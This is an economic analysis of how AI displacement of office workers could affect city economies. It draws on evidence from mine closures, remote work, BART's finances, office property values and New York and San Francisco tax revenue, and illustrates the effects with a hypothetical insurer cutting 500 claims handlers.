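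In theory, falling costs should bring some employers back. If the growth pattern in Bartik and Sotherland's brief also applied to job losses, losing 100 traded jobs would lead to the loss of 90 other jobs after two years, and cheaper land and labour would restore 40 of them by the fifth year. Lower rents would also help some cafés survive on fewer customers. But homes and offices remain when people leave, so rents may fall for longer than they would have risen in a boom. Cheap housing can also keep people in a place with little work.

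Appalachia had no such rebound. The loss of payroll jobs was still 4 percent in 2019 and reached 6 percent in 2021, although the pandemic may explain the increase. Nason and colleagues also cite research on Polish mining towns, where closures cut men's employment rate by 3 percentage points at first and 8 in the long run. In Britain, by contrast, some workers moved into manufacturing after the pit closures of the 1980s, though wages and population still fell. The Appalachian record is probably too bleak a guide for most office districts, because an empty office beside a main station is more attractive to a new employer than a remote mining valley.

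### What carries over to office work

Each euro of lost pay should reduce local spending by a broadly similar amount whether the workers were miners or claims handlers, after allowing for differences in benefits and savings. The finding that better-paid jobs support more local jobs should also apply to AI automation, so a city would lose more local jobs if consultants' work were automated than if the same number of claims handlers' posts were.

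Applying a multiplier estimated from factory jobs to office jobs is also less of a problem than it seems. Osman and Kemeny found that manufacturing's multiplier was no higher than that of the average traded sector, and Bartik and Sotherland found that jobs in all industries have multiplier effects, not only jobs in traded industries. An analyst should still check how a study classified services. In Moretti's US figures and in the Swedish ones, insurers are part of the local sector, so their claims handlers are counted among the jobs that factories support.

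Automation differs most from a mine closure in that the employer stays in business and keeps buying from some local suppliers. The 2010s estimate of one additional job lost per coal job lost is therefore probably too high for an insurer that automates but keeps its customers. The 1980s bust is a somewhat closer comparison, because Black and colleagues list better mining technology among its causes, alongside cheaper oil and competition from western mines. Its multiplier of 0.35 is also near the bottom of the range, although low-paid local work and long distances between towns may partly explain why.

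Automation also differs from a mine failure because it saves wages, which the owners may spend nearby. Local services may therefore lose less from automation than any of these multipliers imply.

Moretti's estimates cover changes over ten years, so they suit an employer that shrinks gradually by leaving posts unfilled. They are less suitable for the first year after a layoff, when severance and benefits still support household spending.

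None of these multipliers can simply be scaled up to a whole country. The regressions compare cities and include a separate term for each period, which removes any change shared by all of them. If AI cut office employment by 5 percent in every city, the estimates would exclude both that loss and any fall in spending it caused.

Moretti and Thulin argue that the national multiplier for local services is smaller than the local one, because a growing city can draw workers from other cities, while a growing country mostly has to take them from other jobs. The same reasoning implies that when an industry cuts jobs, its workers become available to other industries. Like the similar assumption in the *Green Book*, this argument is much weaker if many offices cut staff at once, because a claims handler who would have moved to another city for work may find that insurers there have stopped hiring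 too.

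## What remote work showed about commuting, catering and city-centre services

The local multipliers measured around mines and factories combine two losses, because a laid-off worker stops both earning and travelling to work. Remote work separated these losses. From 2020, millions of office workers stayed at home on full pay, so they stopped buying lunch near the office because they were no longer there, not because they had lost income. Qian and Su (2025), in *Remote Work and Consumer Cities*, cite a survey in which Americans still did 29 percent of their paid working hours away from the office in mid-2024.

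Remote work is a good guide to how much spending an office district would lose to AI displacement, but it is much less reliable for estimating the effect on the rest of the city. A claims handler who works from home still has €10 a day for lunch and may spend it at a nearby café. Over 100 working days, the station district loses €1,000 and businesses near the handler's home gain up to €1,000. When the handler in the earlier example was out of work for the same period, the district also lost €1,000, but sellers elsewhere lost another €500.

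### How spending moved in England and Wales

De Fraja, Matheson and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 35,000 working-age adults in Britain for *Remote working and the new geography of local service spending*. They asked how much people had spent near their workplace and how much they had worked remotely before the pandemic, and how much remote work they and their employers planned for after 2022. The spending covers things people buy wherever they happen to be, such as coffee, sandwiches, haircuts and after-work drinks. The researchers then used census records to find where people in each occupation lived and worked, across 7,201 neighbourhoods of about 8,000 residents each.

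For each occupation, the change in a neighbourhood's spending is

ΔS = (r₂₀₂₂ − r₂₀₁₉) × s × (R − W)

- r is the share of work done remotely in each year.
- s is what a worker in that occupation spends near work.
- R is the number of people in the occupation who live in the neighbourhood.
- W is the number who have their workplace there.

The total for an area is the sum across occupations. Suppose 10,000 office workers have their workplace in a district and 1,000 office workers live there. Each would spend €2,000 a year near work if they came in every day. If the remote share rises from 10 to 30 percent, the district loses 0.2 × €2,000 × (10,000 − 1,000), or €3.6 million a year. A suburb where 3,000 office workers live and 500 have their workplace gains €1 million a year.

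De Fraja and colleagues also calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in local spending for each 1 percent change in the amount of work done in the neighbourhood. The average is 0.246, so 20 percent fewer commuters would reduce spending by about 5 percent. Most neighbourhoods fall between 0 and 0.5, but financial districts approach 1.

The elasticity varies with workers' share of local sales. If every worker spends the same amount, losing 1 percent of them cuts their total spending by 1 percent and leaves other customers' spending unchanged, so the elasticity equals that share. The share is high in a financial district because few tourists or shoppers go there.

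If 10,000 people work in the insurer's station district, losing 500 handlers removes 5 percent of them. Local sales fall by 1.25 percent if the elasticity is 0.25, and by 4.5 percent if it is 0.9. The loss is €1 million in both cases, but other customers spend €60 million a year in the low-elasticity district and only about €2 million in the high-elasticity one. The same loss could close several cafés in the high-elasticity district and have little visible effect in the other. An analyst should look for the workers' share of sales in the district concerned instead of using 0.246, which is an average over mostly residential neighbourhoods.

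A staff canteen has no passing trade, so its elasticity is about 1. Remote work can still be a misleading guide to how layoffs would affect a caterer's costs. If hybrid staff all come in on the same days, the caterer sells fewer meals a week but needs as many cooks as before on the busiest day. Layoffs reduce demand on the busiest day too, so the caterer can cut kitchen staff sooner.

### A projection of 8,000 lost jobs

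De Fraja and colleagues expect one central London neighbourhood with 9,721 residents to lose 8,000 jobs in retail, hospitality and similar services. The 161 neighbourhoods that gain most, home to 1.55 million people, would together gain as many jobs as that one loses. Across England and Wales, 1,884 neighbourhoods lose work to other places and 5,317 gain it, but the average loss of service jobs is about three times the average gain.

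These figures are projections, not counts of jobs that disappeared. They apply pre-pandemic spending habits to the rise in remote work that people expected after the pandemic, about 20 percentage points. They also assume that a 1 percent fall in spending removes 1 percent of service jobs. De Fraja and colleagues call this conservative, because a small fall in sales can force a business with fixed costs to close. But the assumption could also overstate job losses, since a café may keep its whole staff through a slow year.

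The study's most important assumption for AI is that spending moves without shrinking. It assumes that people working from home buy as many coffees and lunches as they did at the office, only somewhere else. De Fraja and colleagues recognise that a stocked kitchen could reduce such purchases and that loneliness could increase them. If people spent a third less when working at home, the hypothetical suburb would gain €600,000 instead of €1 million. Suburbs may also miss some of the gain because the areas with the most new demand tend to have few shops.

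Sales data partly support the idea that spending moved to where remote workers live. The number of purchases at Pret A Manger, a sandwich chain, settled above its pre-pandemic level in the London suburbs and well below it near the City's offices. Between 2019 and 2022, revenue in local services held up best where the daytime population had grown most, but it fell in most areas. De Fraja and colleagues attribute the fall to the rising cost of living and labour shortages, though people eating lunch at home would produce the same pattern.

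For displacement, an analyst can adapt the formula by leaving out R, because a handler who loses the job takes no lunch budget home. The district's loss is then

ΔS = −d × s × W

where d is the share of its jobs that AI displaces. With 5 percent of 10,000 jobs, this gives the familiar €1 million, or less if the handlers often worked from home. The losses near their homes still depend on their lost income.

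### Service jobs near the office

In *The Impact of Remote Work on Local Employment* (2022), Dalton, Dey and Loewenstein, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, used a survey of more than 300,000 private employers to estimate how much remote work had increased in each occupation. From this they calculated how many workers had stopped coming into each census tract, a small statistical neighbourhood, and how many residents had stopped leaving it. They then compared actual employment in September 2021 with the 2019 average.

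A 10 percent fall in this measure of foot traffic reduced jobs in accommodation and food services by 1.7 percent and jobs in retail by 1.6 percent. The same calculation for 2017 to 2019, before the shift to remote work, showed no significant effect in either industry, which makes it less likely that these tracts were already in decline.

For the 1.7 percent estimate, Dalton and colleagues measured the change in foot traffic relative to the number of adults who live in the tract, not the number who work there. If 2,000 adults live in the station district, losing 500 commuters counts as a 25 percent fall, which implies 4.3 percent fewer food-service jobs. If 20,000 adults live there, the same loss counts as a 2.5 percent fall, which implies 0.4 percent fewer. Applying the estimate to the 5 percent fall in commuters would wrongly give 0.9 percent in both cases.

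The estimate may also reflect more than lost custom from commuters. Wholesalers, who seldom depend on people walking past, lost jobs at almost the same rate as restaurants. Something else may have contributed to job losses in the districts that lost commuters, and in September 2021 the pandemic is an obvious candidate.

In *The Geography of Remote Work*, Althoff, Eckert and colleagues (2021) examined which US workers lost the most hours. In information, finance, professional services and company management, 79 percent of US jobs could be done remotely, and big cities specialise in these industries. Althoff and colleagues divided the country into denser and less dense areas, each with about half of all employment. In January 2021, people in the denser half who worked outside those four industries made up 41 percent of US workers but accounted for almost 60 percent of the hours lost over the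 previous year. Within the four industries, hours fell by about the same amount in both halves.

This group includes factory workers and teachers as well as cooks and hairdressers, so the 60 percent figure doesn't cover only low-paid service workers. Althoff and colleagues support their explanation with data showing that visits to restaurants, hotels, bars and barbers fell most in neighbourhoods where many people in the four industries lived. The link was weaker for neighbourhoods where those people worked, so lunches near the office can't have been the main loss. Many well-paid workers had temporarily left the city, and others hardly went out.

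### Mistaking fear of infection for remote work

*Remote Work by High-Skill Workers Hurt Local Service Economies* (2021), an NBER summary of the same research, warned that the densest cities could permanently lose skilled residents and the businesses that served them if remote work lasted. Remote work did last, but only part of the warning came true.

Qian and Su explain why with a model of a city centre and a suburb. In slightly simplified notation, the number of visits to the centre's restaurants, shops and entertainment is

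visits = N₁x₁ + N₂(ωφ + x₂)

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people living in the centre and the suburb.
- x₁ and x₂ are the shares of each group who go out in the centre in their free time.
- ω is the share of work done on site.
- φ is the number of visits that come with on-site work, such as lunches.

Remote work lowers ω. It also leads some people to move out of the centre, which lowers N₁. Fear of infection lowers x₁ and x₂, because people also stay at home in their free time. All four fell at once in 2020, so a count of visits doesn't show how much each contributed to the decline. Once the fear had passed, x₁ and x₂ could recover while ω stayed low.

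In a hypothetical district, office attendance falls by 60 percent in April 2020 and café sales fall by 80 percent. An analyst who mistakenly attributes the whole fall in sales to missing commuters gets an elasticity of 1.33. If attendance later settles at 30 percent below normal, the analyst predicts a permanent 40 percent loss of sales. But if commuters had provided half the cafés' sales before the pandemic, the lasting loss would be only 15 percent.

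Althoff and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the disease. They compared neighbourhoods within the same city and month, and their results barely changed when they controlled for the number of local cases. But residents of one neighbourhood can be more cautious than those of another with the same number of cases. People with office jobs and large flats could more easily avoid restaurants than people who had to go out to work. The data ended in January 2021, before anyone could see which habits would last.

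### Commuter districts stayed down while leisure districts recovered

Qian and Su used mobile-phone records of visits and data on card and other electronic payments, both up to mid-2024. They rated each US census tract by the share of nearby commuters whose jobs could be done remotely and by how many people visited its restaurants, shops and entertainment venues before the pandemic. This let them track districts that had relied on commuters separately from districts where people went for fun.

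Districts that had relied on commuters had not fully recovered by 2024. A share of remote-capable jobs one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values spread) above average reduced visits to local businesses by about 1.2 to 1.3 percent in 2020 and by about 1 percent in 2024. The effect on the number of payments was similar in size by 2024, but hard to distinguish from zero. These estimates are too small to indicate the station café's losses, partly because Qian and Su averaged commuters over a three-mile radius. They are better evidence of how long the losses lasted than of how large they were near offices.

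The leisure districts more than recovered. Tracts with one standard deviation more restaurants, shops and similar businesses had 2 percent fewer visits in 2020 than in 2019, but by 2024 visits were 0.7 percent above their 2019 level and payments were 2.5 percent above theirs. The recovery is less certain than Qian and Su suggest. When they instead identified leisure districts by the number of payments before the pandemic, visits were up 2.4 percent in 2024 but payments were still down 1.7 percent. This may be because some tracts had an unusually good year just before the pandemic and would have fallen back anyway.

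By mid-2024, visits to restaurants, shops and entertainment in central New York and Chicago had almost returned to their pre-pandemic level, although commuting had not. San Francisco's recovery was weaker. Across the United States, businesses within five miles of a downtown received a larger share of all payments than before 2020. Rents in these areas continued to fall behind those in the suburbs, so the forecast that centres would lose residents has been more accurate than the forecast that they would lose customers.

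Free time seems to explain part of the recovery. In phone records from 2019 to mid-2023, workers spent 12 percent more of their time in popular leisure districts on days away from their workplace. Some of those days were holidays, so Qian and Su repeated the test using only weekdays when a person was regularly absent. The effect on the day itself shrank to about 2 percent. It was about 9 percent when they included the days just before and after, because people also went out more when they expected to work from home the next day.

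This does little for the café beside the office. In the simpler comparison, workers spent about 2 percent less time in city centres overall on days away from their workplace. The extra evenings out benefit other areas, such as a theatre district across town. An estimate for a whole city can include some of that gain, but one for the station district should not.

A laid-off handler has even more free time than a remote worker, but less money. In the model, income has no effect on how often people go out, which is reasonable for remote workers on full pay but not for unemployed households. The recovery of leisure districts after 2021 is therefore weak evidence that they would also recover from AI layoffs.

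### Half the passengers on the same railway

Like cafés, public transport lost commuters, but it can't shrink as easily. BART, the commuter railway that connects San Francisco with its suburbs, is an extreme case because it used to depend heavily on fares. According to BART's *FY27 Preliminary Operating and Capital Budget* (2026), fares and parking brought in $520 million in the year to June 2019, about two-thirds of operating costs. For the year to June 2027, BART expects $323 million, less than a third.

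BART passengers have been coming back slowly. The San Mateo Daily Journal (2026) reported that ridership was at about 56 percent of its 2019 level in June 2026, the best month since the pandemic began, helped by big sporting and community events. Night and weekend travel has recovered faster than commuting, much as leisure districts recovered faster than office districts. BART blames its financial crisis on remote work but credits recent growth partly to falling crime, so some of the missing passengers had apparently stayed away for reasons unrelated to where they worked.

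A half-empty train needs the same driver, track, signals and stations as a full one. BART can save electricity by running shorter trains, but power accounts for only $66 million of its $1.05 billion in operating costs, compared with $794 million for labour. Running fewer trains also saves little. BART (2026) estimates that it would have to cut service by 65 to 85 percent to save 20 to 40 percent of its costs. Cuts that deep would also drive away more passengers and further reduce fare revenue, creating the kind of feedback loop described at the start.

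Almost every dollar of lost fares therefore adds a dollar to the deficit. If AI displacement removed 5 percent of BART's passengers, BART would lose about $15 million a year in fares and save hardly anything. A café that sells fewer sandwiches can offset part of the lost revenue by buying fewer ingredients.

Nearly $2 billion in emergency aid kept BART's trains running after 2020, but by 2026 that money was almost gone and BART faced an annual gap of $375 million. It planned to cut about 1,170 jobs if voters rejected a new sales tax. In November 2026, voters in five counties approved the tax, and BART's general manager said the threatened service cuts would not happen (Rasmus, 2026, *BART General Manager*). The tax is expected to raise $980 million a year for all the region's transport agencies (Russell, 2026, *'The Bay Area has spoken'*). An analyst who assumed that lost fares led directly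 to lost transport jobs would have wrongly counted those 1,170 jobs as lost, when taxpayers saved them.

The new tax also changes how AI displacement would affect BART. BART expects about $308 million from the tax in its first full year, in addition to about $325 million a year from an older sales tax. Together, the two taxes would bring in nearly twice what passengers pay. Remote workers kept their pay and continued to buy taxable goods, even if they bought them elsewhere. Displaced workers would buy less, so BART could lose tax revenue even from people who had never taken its trains.

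### What carries over to AI displacement

The table shows which of these findings an analyst can use for AI displacement. "Too high" and "too low" refer to the estimated loss.

| Finding | What carries over | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| De Fraja and colleagues: average elasticity of 0.246, near 1 in financial districts | The fall in sales around an office, if the analyst knows the workers' share of those sales | Too low if the average is used for a financial district; too high if the displaced staff rarely came in |
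| De Fraja and colleagues: other neighbourhoods gain what centres lose | Very little | Too low, because displaced workers have less to spend near home |
| De Fraja and colleagues: 8,000 service jobs lost in one neighbourhood | The concentration of losses in a few places | Too high, unless AI removes as many trips as remote work did |
| Dalton and colleagues: 1.7 percent fewer food and accommodation jobs for 10 percent less foot traffic | A rough check on job losses in one district, measured against its adult residents | Too high if the pandemic caused part of the effect; too low because the missing commuters still had their pay |
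| Althoff and colleagues: almost 60 percent of lost hours fell on workers outside office services in dense areas | Which workers are at risk | Too high, because closures and fear of infection added to the loss |
| Qian and Su: commuter districts were still down in 2024 | The loss can last for years | Too low for a single office district, because the study averages over a wide area |
| Qian and Su: leisure districts recovered | Evenings out by people who keep their jobs and pay | Too low, because displaced workers gain time but lose income |
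| BART: fares fell much faster than costs | Lost fares go almost entirely into the deficit | Too high for fares if AI removes fewer trips; too low for sales tax, which remote work affected less |

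## Office property and city tax revenue

Lost office jobs take years to affect a city's property tax revenue because tenants keep paying rent until their leases end. Employers with fewer staff eventually lease less space, and landlords with empty floors cut rents. Buildings that earn less are worth less, so some owners can't repay their loans, and the city's assessors eventually lower the buildings' taxable values.

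| Step | Usual delay |
|---|---|
| The employer gives up space | Until the lease ends, on average three to four years away if leases run for seven |
| Landlords cut rents on new leases | Within about a year |
| The building's total rent falls | Gradually, as each old lease ends |
| The building loses value | At once in property companies' share prices, often years later in sale prices |
| Lenders lose money | Usually when the loan falls due and the owner can't refinance it |
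| Assessors lower the taxable value | About two years after the income falls in New York, often phased in |
| The city collects less tax | In the same tax year, unless the city raises the rate |

The lease usually causes the longest delay. Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2024), in *Work From Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse*, followed office leases in 105 US markets through the pandemic. Only 44 percent of the leases in force at the end of 2019 came up for renewal in the next four years, and 33 percent in New York. Nearly all the other tenants kept paying for offices that few people used.

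Tenants also cut their space by less than attendance fell. By the end of 2023, firms that expected staff in the office two or three days a week had cut their space by 9 percent, and firms that expected them one day or less had cut it by 41 percent. Some of these firms were still waiting for leases to end. Layoffs should eventually free more space per absent worker than hybrid work does, because they also reduce attendance on the busiest day.

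Suppose the insurer cuts its 500 jobs in 2027 and, when its lease on five floors ends in December 2030, renews for only three. Assessors in New York used landlords' 2024 income for the tax year that began in July 2026, according to the NYC Department of Finance's *Department of Finance Publishes Fiscal Year 2027 Tentative Property Tax Assessment Roll* (2026). On that timetable, the landlord's lower 2031 income would first reduce the tax bill in July 2033, six years after the layoffs. By then another tenant might have taken the two vacated floors.

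### A building whose income falls by 10 percent

The simplest way to value an office building is to assume that its income will grow at a constant rate:

V = D/(R − G)

D is the building's yearly income after running costs, R is the yearly return that investors require (the discount rate), and G is the expected growth rate of the income. A building that earns €5 million a year is worth €100 million if R is 7 percent and G is 2 percent. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent fall in income, first with the discount rate unchanged and then with it one percentage point higher. In both cases the owner has borrowed 65 percent of the original value, which was typical in the United States before 2020.

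| € million | Before | Income down 10%, R at 7% | Income down 10%, R at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Market value | 100.0 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| Loan | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Owner's stake | 35.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| Assessed value, at a fixed 9% | 55.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The higher discount rate costs the owner another €15 million but doesn't reduce the city's tax revenue. Most US cities assess commercial buildings by dividing their income by a rate that officials set, 9 percent in this example. Unless officials also raise that rate, the assessment changes only when income does. An analyst who applies a fall in market prices directly to the tax base will therefore overstate the city's loss when higher interest rates caused part of the fall.

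When an office building loses tenants, its income falls by a larger percentage than its occupancy because some costs don't shrink with occupancy. Gupta and colleagues set fixed costs at 20 percent of rent and variable costs at 23 percent in their model of New York. At those rates, a full building that loses 7.4 percent of its tenants loses 10 percent of its income.

The lender in the example is still safe, since the building is worth more than the loan. But when the loan falls due, a bank that lends 65 percent of the building's €75 million value will offer only €48.75 million, and the owner will have to find the other €16.25 million. If the building had instead lost 65 percent of its value, the owner would lose their whole investment and the lender would lose 46 percent of the loan. Such losses matter most to medium-sized US banks, which hold about a quarter of their assets in commercial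 property loans. They don't directly reduce property tax, because whoever ends up owning the building still has to pay it.

### The estimate of a 46 percent fall

Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), published in the *American Economic Review*, is the best-known estimate of how remote work affected office values. It puts the long-run fall in the value of New York's offices at 46 percent and the loss for all US office markets at $556.8 billion.

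Average sale prices would not give a reliable estimate of office values, because few offices sold after 2019 and those that did were not typical. The 2024 draft starts from rents instead. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, US landlords' rent revenue fell by 15.3 percent after inflation, although only 44 percent of leases had come up for renewal. If the remaining leases followed the same pattern, revenue would fall by 15.3/0.44, or about 35 percent. Under the simple formula above, with an unchanged discount rate, office values would fall by the same percentage.

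The full model adds vacancies, running costs, recessions and an adjustment period of unknown length, during which tenants renew fewer leases and rents grow more slowly. The period continues into the next year with probability p, so a higher p means a larger loss. To choose p, Gupta and colleagues used the share prices of three companies that own mostly top-quality New York offices. The shares fell 36 percent in 2020. Given the companies' debts, that corresponds to a 23 percent fall in the value of their buildings. The model reproduces the 23 percent fall when p is 0.875, which gives an expected adjustment period of 1/(1 − 0.875), or eight years.

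In the model, with the same p, New York's whole office stock lost 46.7 percent of its value in 2020 and would still be down 46.5 percent on average in 2030. If the adjustment is still under way in 2030, which has a 39 percent probability, the stock would be down 67 percent. If the adjustment is expected to take four years instead of eight, the initial loss is 40 percent.

The average combines very different results for the best buildings and the rest. The best buildings, those with rents in the top tenth of their area or less than five years old, would be worth 13 percent less in 2030 than in 2019, while all the others together would be worth 76 percent less. Cities also differ greatly, with a long-run fall of 63 percent in San Francisco and 15 percent in Charlotte, North Carolina. Gupta and colleagues modelled only these two cities and New York separately. For every other market, they combined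 local rent revenue with New York's change in the price of each dollar of revenue, so much of the $556.8 billion depends on New York being representative of places like Dallas.

The estimate grew between drafts. Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh (2022), an earlier version of the paper, estimated a slight recovery in values after the first shock.

| Version | Fall in 2020 | Long-run fall | Loss in dollars |
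|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 working paper | 45% | 39% | $453 billion |
| 2024 draft | 46.7% | 46.5% | $556.8 billion |
| 2026 published article | | 46% | $556.8 billion |

The dollar figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a long-run loss and the $556.8 billion is the loss up to the end of 2023. The agreement between the last two versions does not mean that later events confirmed the estimate, because the lease data in the 2024 draft stop in December 2023 and the published national figure is exactly the same. Manhattan's office market began to recover in the summer of 2024.

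Analysts should also avoid combining this percentage with a dollar value from another source. The 2024 draft implies that New York's offices were worth about $142 billion at the end of 2023. The city's Comptroller, who counted more buildings and used data from the property data firm CoStar, put them at roughly $472 billion in October 2025.

### How the doom-loop forecast turned out

Gupta and colleagues warned that falling office values could start an "urban doom loop", though they did not predict that they would. A city that collects less tax has to cut services or raise tax rates, because it must balance its budget. Residents and firms then leave, property values fall again, and the city collects even less.

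In June 2023, New York City's Comptroller published several scenarios for taxes on Manhattan offices, including an optimistic one and a "doomsday" one in which taxes fell every year from fiscal 2025 to 2027. (The city's fiscal years end in June.) The NYC Comptroller's *NYC's Office Market* (2025) found that the actual tax levies for fiscal 2025 and 2026 had stayed close to the optimistic scenario. It also found that average asking rents in Manhattan's main business districts were still 16 percent below their level at the end of 2019, and nearly 35 percent below it after inflation.

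The tax base could grow while most office space earned less because developers added a lot of expensive new space, and tenants moved into it from cheaper buildings. Suppose a district has 10 million square feet of old offices that earn $30 a square foot, or $300 million a year. Their income falls by 20 percent, to $240 million, while a developer opens 1 million square feet that earn $80 a square foot. The district now earns $320 million, and its tax base has grown by 7 percent.

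Something similar happened in Manhattan. In each of the four fiscal years before the review, occupied space grew in buildings with CoStar's top rating, five stars, and shrank in lower-rated buildings. Asking rents also cover only space available for lease, most of which is in the weaker buildings.

Leases and assessment rules add to the gap. A tenant that signed a lease in 2018 was probably still paying its old rent in 2023, and income from that year largely determined the fiscal 2026 assessments. Owners of some weaker buildings may also be paying too much tax. Taxable values of Class B (mid-grade) offices rose 2.6 percent for fiscal 2025 despite the weak market. GlobeSt's *No Sign of Distress in NYC's Annual Tax Assessments* (2024) attributed the increase to how the city calculates values. Commercial Observer's *New NYC Assessment Roll Means Higher Taxes Are On the Way* complained of a general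 reluctance to lower them.

Inflation makes the tax record look better than it was. Bubny reports in Connect CRE, a property news site, that the taxable value of the city's offices rose from $66.9 billion in fiscal 2020 to $71.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to state figures. That is an increase of 7 percent, while consumer prices rose by more than a fifth. The city avoided the falling levies of the doomsday scenario, but its office tax base lost purchasing power as the cost of schools and police went up.

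The fiscal 2027 figures continue this pattern. In January 2026 the Department of Finance put the market value of offices 2.9 percent higher than a year earlier and their assessed value 4.2 percent higher. *NYC Property Tax Assessed Values for 2026-27*, by Rosenberg & Estis, a law firm that represents property owners, reports that market value rose only 2 percent excluding new construction. Consumer prices in the New York area rose 4.6 percent in the year to April. On the final roll, taxable values rose 5 percent for all property types combined, according to Commercial Observer's *NYC Property Taxes Expected to Rise as Values Inch Upward* (2026). The average tax on a trophy office tower rises by $1.20 a square foot to $23.58, and on a Class B office by 44 cents to $15.31.

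Lower office taxes also haven't led to worse services and flight, the later parts of the doom loop. New York has a budget problem, and in July 2026 the mayor's office told city agencies to find savings of 2.5 percent a year. But the NYC Comptroller's *Comments on New York City's Fiscal Year 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026) attributes the problem to spending that grows faster than revenue. The city expects property tax from all sources to rise from $37.3 billion in fiscal 2027 to $40.5 billion in fiscal 2030. Without these budget figures, the cuts could be mistaken for the doom loop.

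People left New York too early to fit the theory. *The Remote Work Revolution* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2022) shows that net migration out of the city jumped in March 2020 and had returned to its earlier rate by autumn 2021. Fear of infection, cramped flats and remote work explain that timing better than office taxes, which had hardly had time to change. In April 2026 the number of New Yorkers with jobs was close to a record high.

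The loop was likely to be weak in New York because taxes on commercial property bring in only 12.4 percent of the city's tax revenue. If all commercial property lost 10 percent of its assessed value, revenue would fall by 1.2 percent. The loop would sustain itself only if that revenue loss made the city so much less attractive that commercial property lost another 10 percent. In Boston, where the share is almost 36 percent, the same fall in value would reduce revenue by 3.6 percent, so a much smaller reaction from residents and firms would sustain the loop. Gupta and colleagues leave the size of that reaction to future research. They estimate that New York would eventually lose 4.2 percent of its revenue, but a 46.5 percent fall in the value of all commercial property would reduce revenue by 5.8 percent. The lower figure would make sense if it covered offices but not shops and hotels.

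*Assessing the Doom Loop* (Chapple, Forouhar and colleagues, Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for New York, San Francisco, Toronto and Vancouver. The study used a machine-learning model to predict assessed values under five scenarios for remote work and recovery. Even in the worst scenario, the loss of downtown commercial property tax had only a minor effect on city budgets and was highly unlikely to start a doom loop.

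Cities lose other revenue sooner than property tax. San Francisco lost about $500 million in business tax because the tax formula depends on where employees physically work. Layoffs caused by AI would also reduce income and sales tax revenue. The Comptroller's estimates for AI, including the shortfall of about $14 billion in the worst scenario, cover only taxes on income, sales and property transactions. They exclude the yearly property tax, where most of the effect would come after the scenarios end in 2030.

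San Francisco is a harder test than New York, but its tax base has still grown slowly. The San Francisco Office of the Assessor-Recorder's *Assessor-Recorder Joaquín Torres Releases 2026-2027 Assessment Roll* reports growth of 2.14 percent, held back by commercial property. California limits the yearly rise in a building's assessment to 2 percent until the building changes hands or the owner builds something new. Many long-held buildings are therefore assessed far below their market value, so their prices can fall a long way before their taxes do. Owners can ask for a temporary reduction if a building's market value falls below its assessment, and the office resolved more than 7,600 appeals in a year.

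### AI companies rent offices while other employers may leave them

AI can also increase demand for offices. By March 2026 OpenAI had leased more than a million square feet in San Francisco, and tenants were looking for a record 8 million square feet across the city at the end of 2025. Yet 30.8 percent of the city's office space was vacant, and downtown foot traffic during weekday working hours was barely half its 2019 level, according to The Real Deal's *Downtown SF foot traffic still sluggish amidst return to office*. Evening and night-time traffic had passed its 2019 level.

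A growing company may lease floors years before it fills them, so leasing doesn't show how many people are working in the offices. OpenAI's latest lease was in Mission Bay, outside the central business district, and the new demand goes mainly to the best buildings. A landlord can therefore recover while the café downstairs does not. The landlord's gain will also take time to reach the city's budget, because California limits increases in assessed value. Higher rents add little to a building's assessment until it is sold, except by restoring any temporary reduction.

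Much of the optimism about offices comes from people who earn money when firms rent them. CBRE, a property broker that collects commissions on leases, forecasts in *AI's Impact on Office Demand* (2026) that US office vacancy will fall from 18.3 percent to 14.5 percent by the end of 2031. In its pessimistic case, AI eliminates the jobs of all workers CBRE considers highly vulnerable, 5 percent of the office workforce, and vacancy reaches 18.7 percent.

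CBRE calls that effect slight because a vacancy rate of 18.7 percent is only 0.4 points above today's. But CBRE forecasts a rate of 14.5 percent without AI, so AI adds 4.2 points, about ten times as much. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. Offices would be 85.5 percent occupied without AI, and losing 5 percent of their workers would empty 4.3 percent of all office space. If AI displaced 10 percent of office workers, vacancy would be about 23 percent.

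The 5 percent figure may well be too low, because it leaves out workers whose jobs AI could do but whom CBRE considers adaptable. An adaptable analyst who is laid off may soon find work, but the old employer still has an empty desk. CBRE rightly notes that cutting remote jobs, which tend to be easier to automate, frees little office space. Fewer new buildings would also help existing landlords, even if demand stayed weak.

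The NYC Comptroller, who has no commissions at stake, expects a slower recovery in Manhattan, with vacancy falling from 19.1 percent in 2026 to 17 percent in 2030. In the Comptroller's worst AI scenario, the city has 146,000 fewer office jobs at the end of 2029 than in the baseline. Assuming 150 square feet per worker, those jobs would have filled 22 million square feet, about 3 percent of the city's office space.

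Three- and four-star buildings would probably bear most of such a loss. In May 2026, vacancy south of 59th Street was 6.9 percent in five-star buildings, lower than before the pandemic, but 15 percent in four-star and 13 percent in three-star buildings. Owners are turning some of these buildings into flats. Conversions and renovations have recently removed about 2 million square feet of lower-rated space a year, while some 75 million stood empty in October 2025. The city encourages conversions with a property tax break, giving up some revenue in the short run to remove offices that might never fill again.

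AI's gains and losses are also likely to land in different cities. Technology firms accounted for 21 percent of US office leasing in the first half of 2026, and nearly two-thirds of that was in the San Francisco Bay Area and Manhattan. CBRE finds that the most vulnerable finance jobs are in back-office cities, where firms process payments and claims. An estimate for a city like the insurer's should therefore include the empty floors beside the station, but it should include a share of the national boom in AI leasing only if AI firms are renting there.

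## Where the saved payroll goes

When the insurer cuts 500 claims handlers, it saves €20 million a year in wages, and somebody else receives that money. To estimate the net effect on demand, an analyst has to work out who receives it, how much of it they spend, how soon and where.

The table shows where one euro of saved wages goes. The 20 cents for AI matches the earlier example, in which the insurer pays a foreign supplier €4 million a year. The other amounts are invented, with profits taxed at 25 percent.

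| Where it goes | Cents | Who spends it next | How soon | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplier | 20 | Its staff and owners, chip makers, power companies | Within months | Abroad |
| Lower premiums | 25 | Policyholders | As policies come up for renewal | Wherever customers live |
| Higher pay for remaining staff | 10 | The 1,500 handlers who stay | From the next pay round | Near their homes and the office |
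| Tax on profits | 11 | The government | After the tax year ends, if at all | Across the country |
| Investment | 14 | Builders, software firms, equipment makers | Over several years | Partly abroad |
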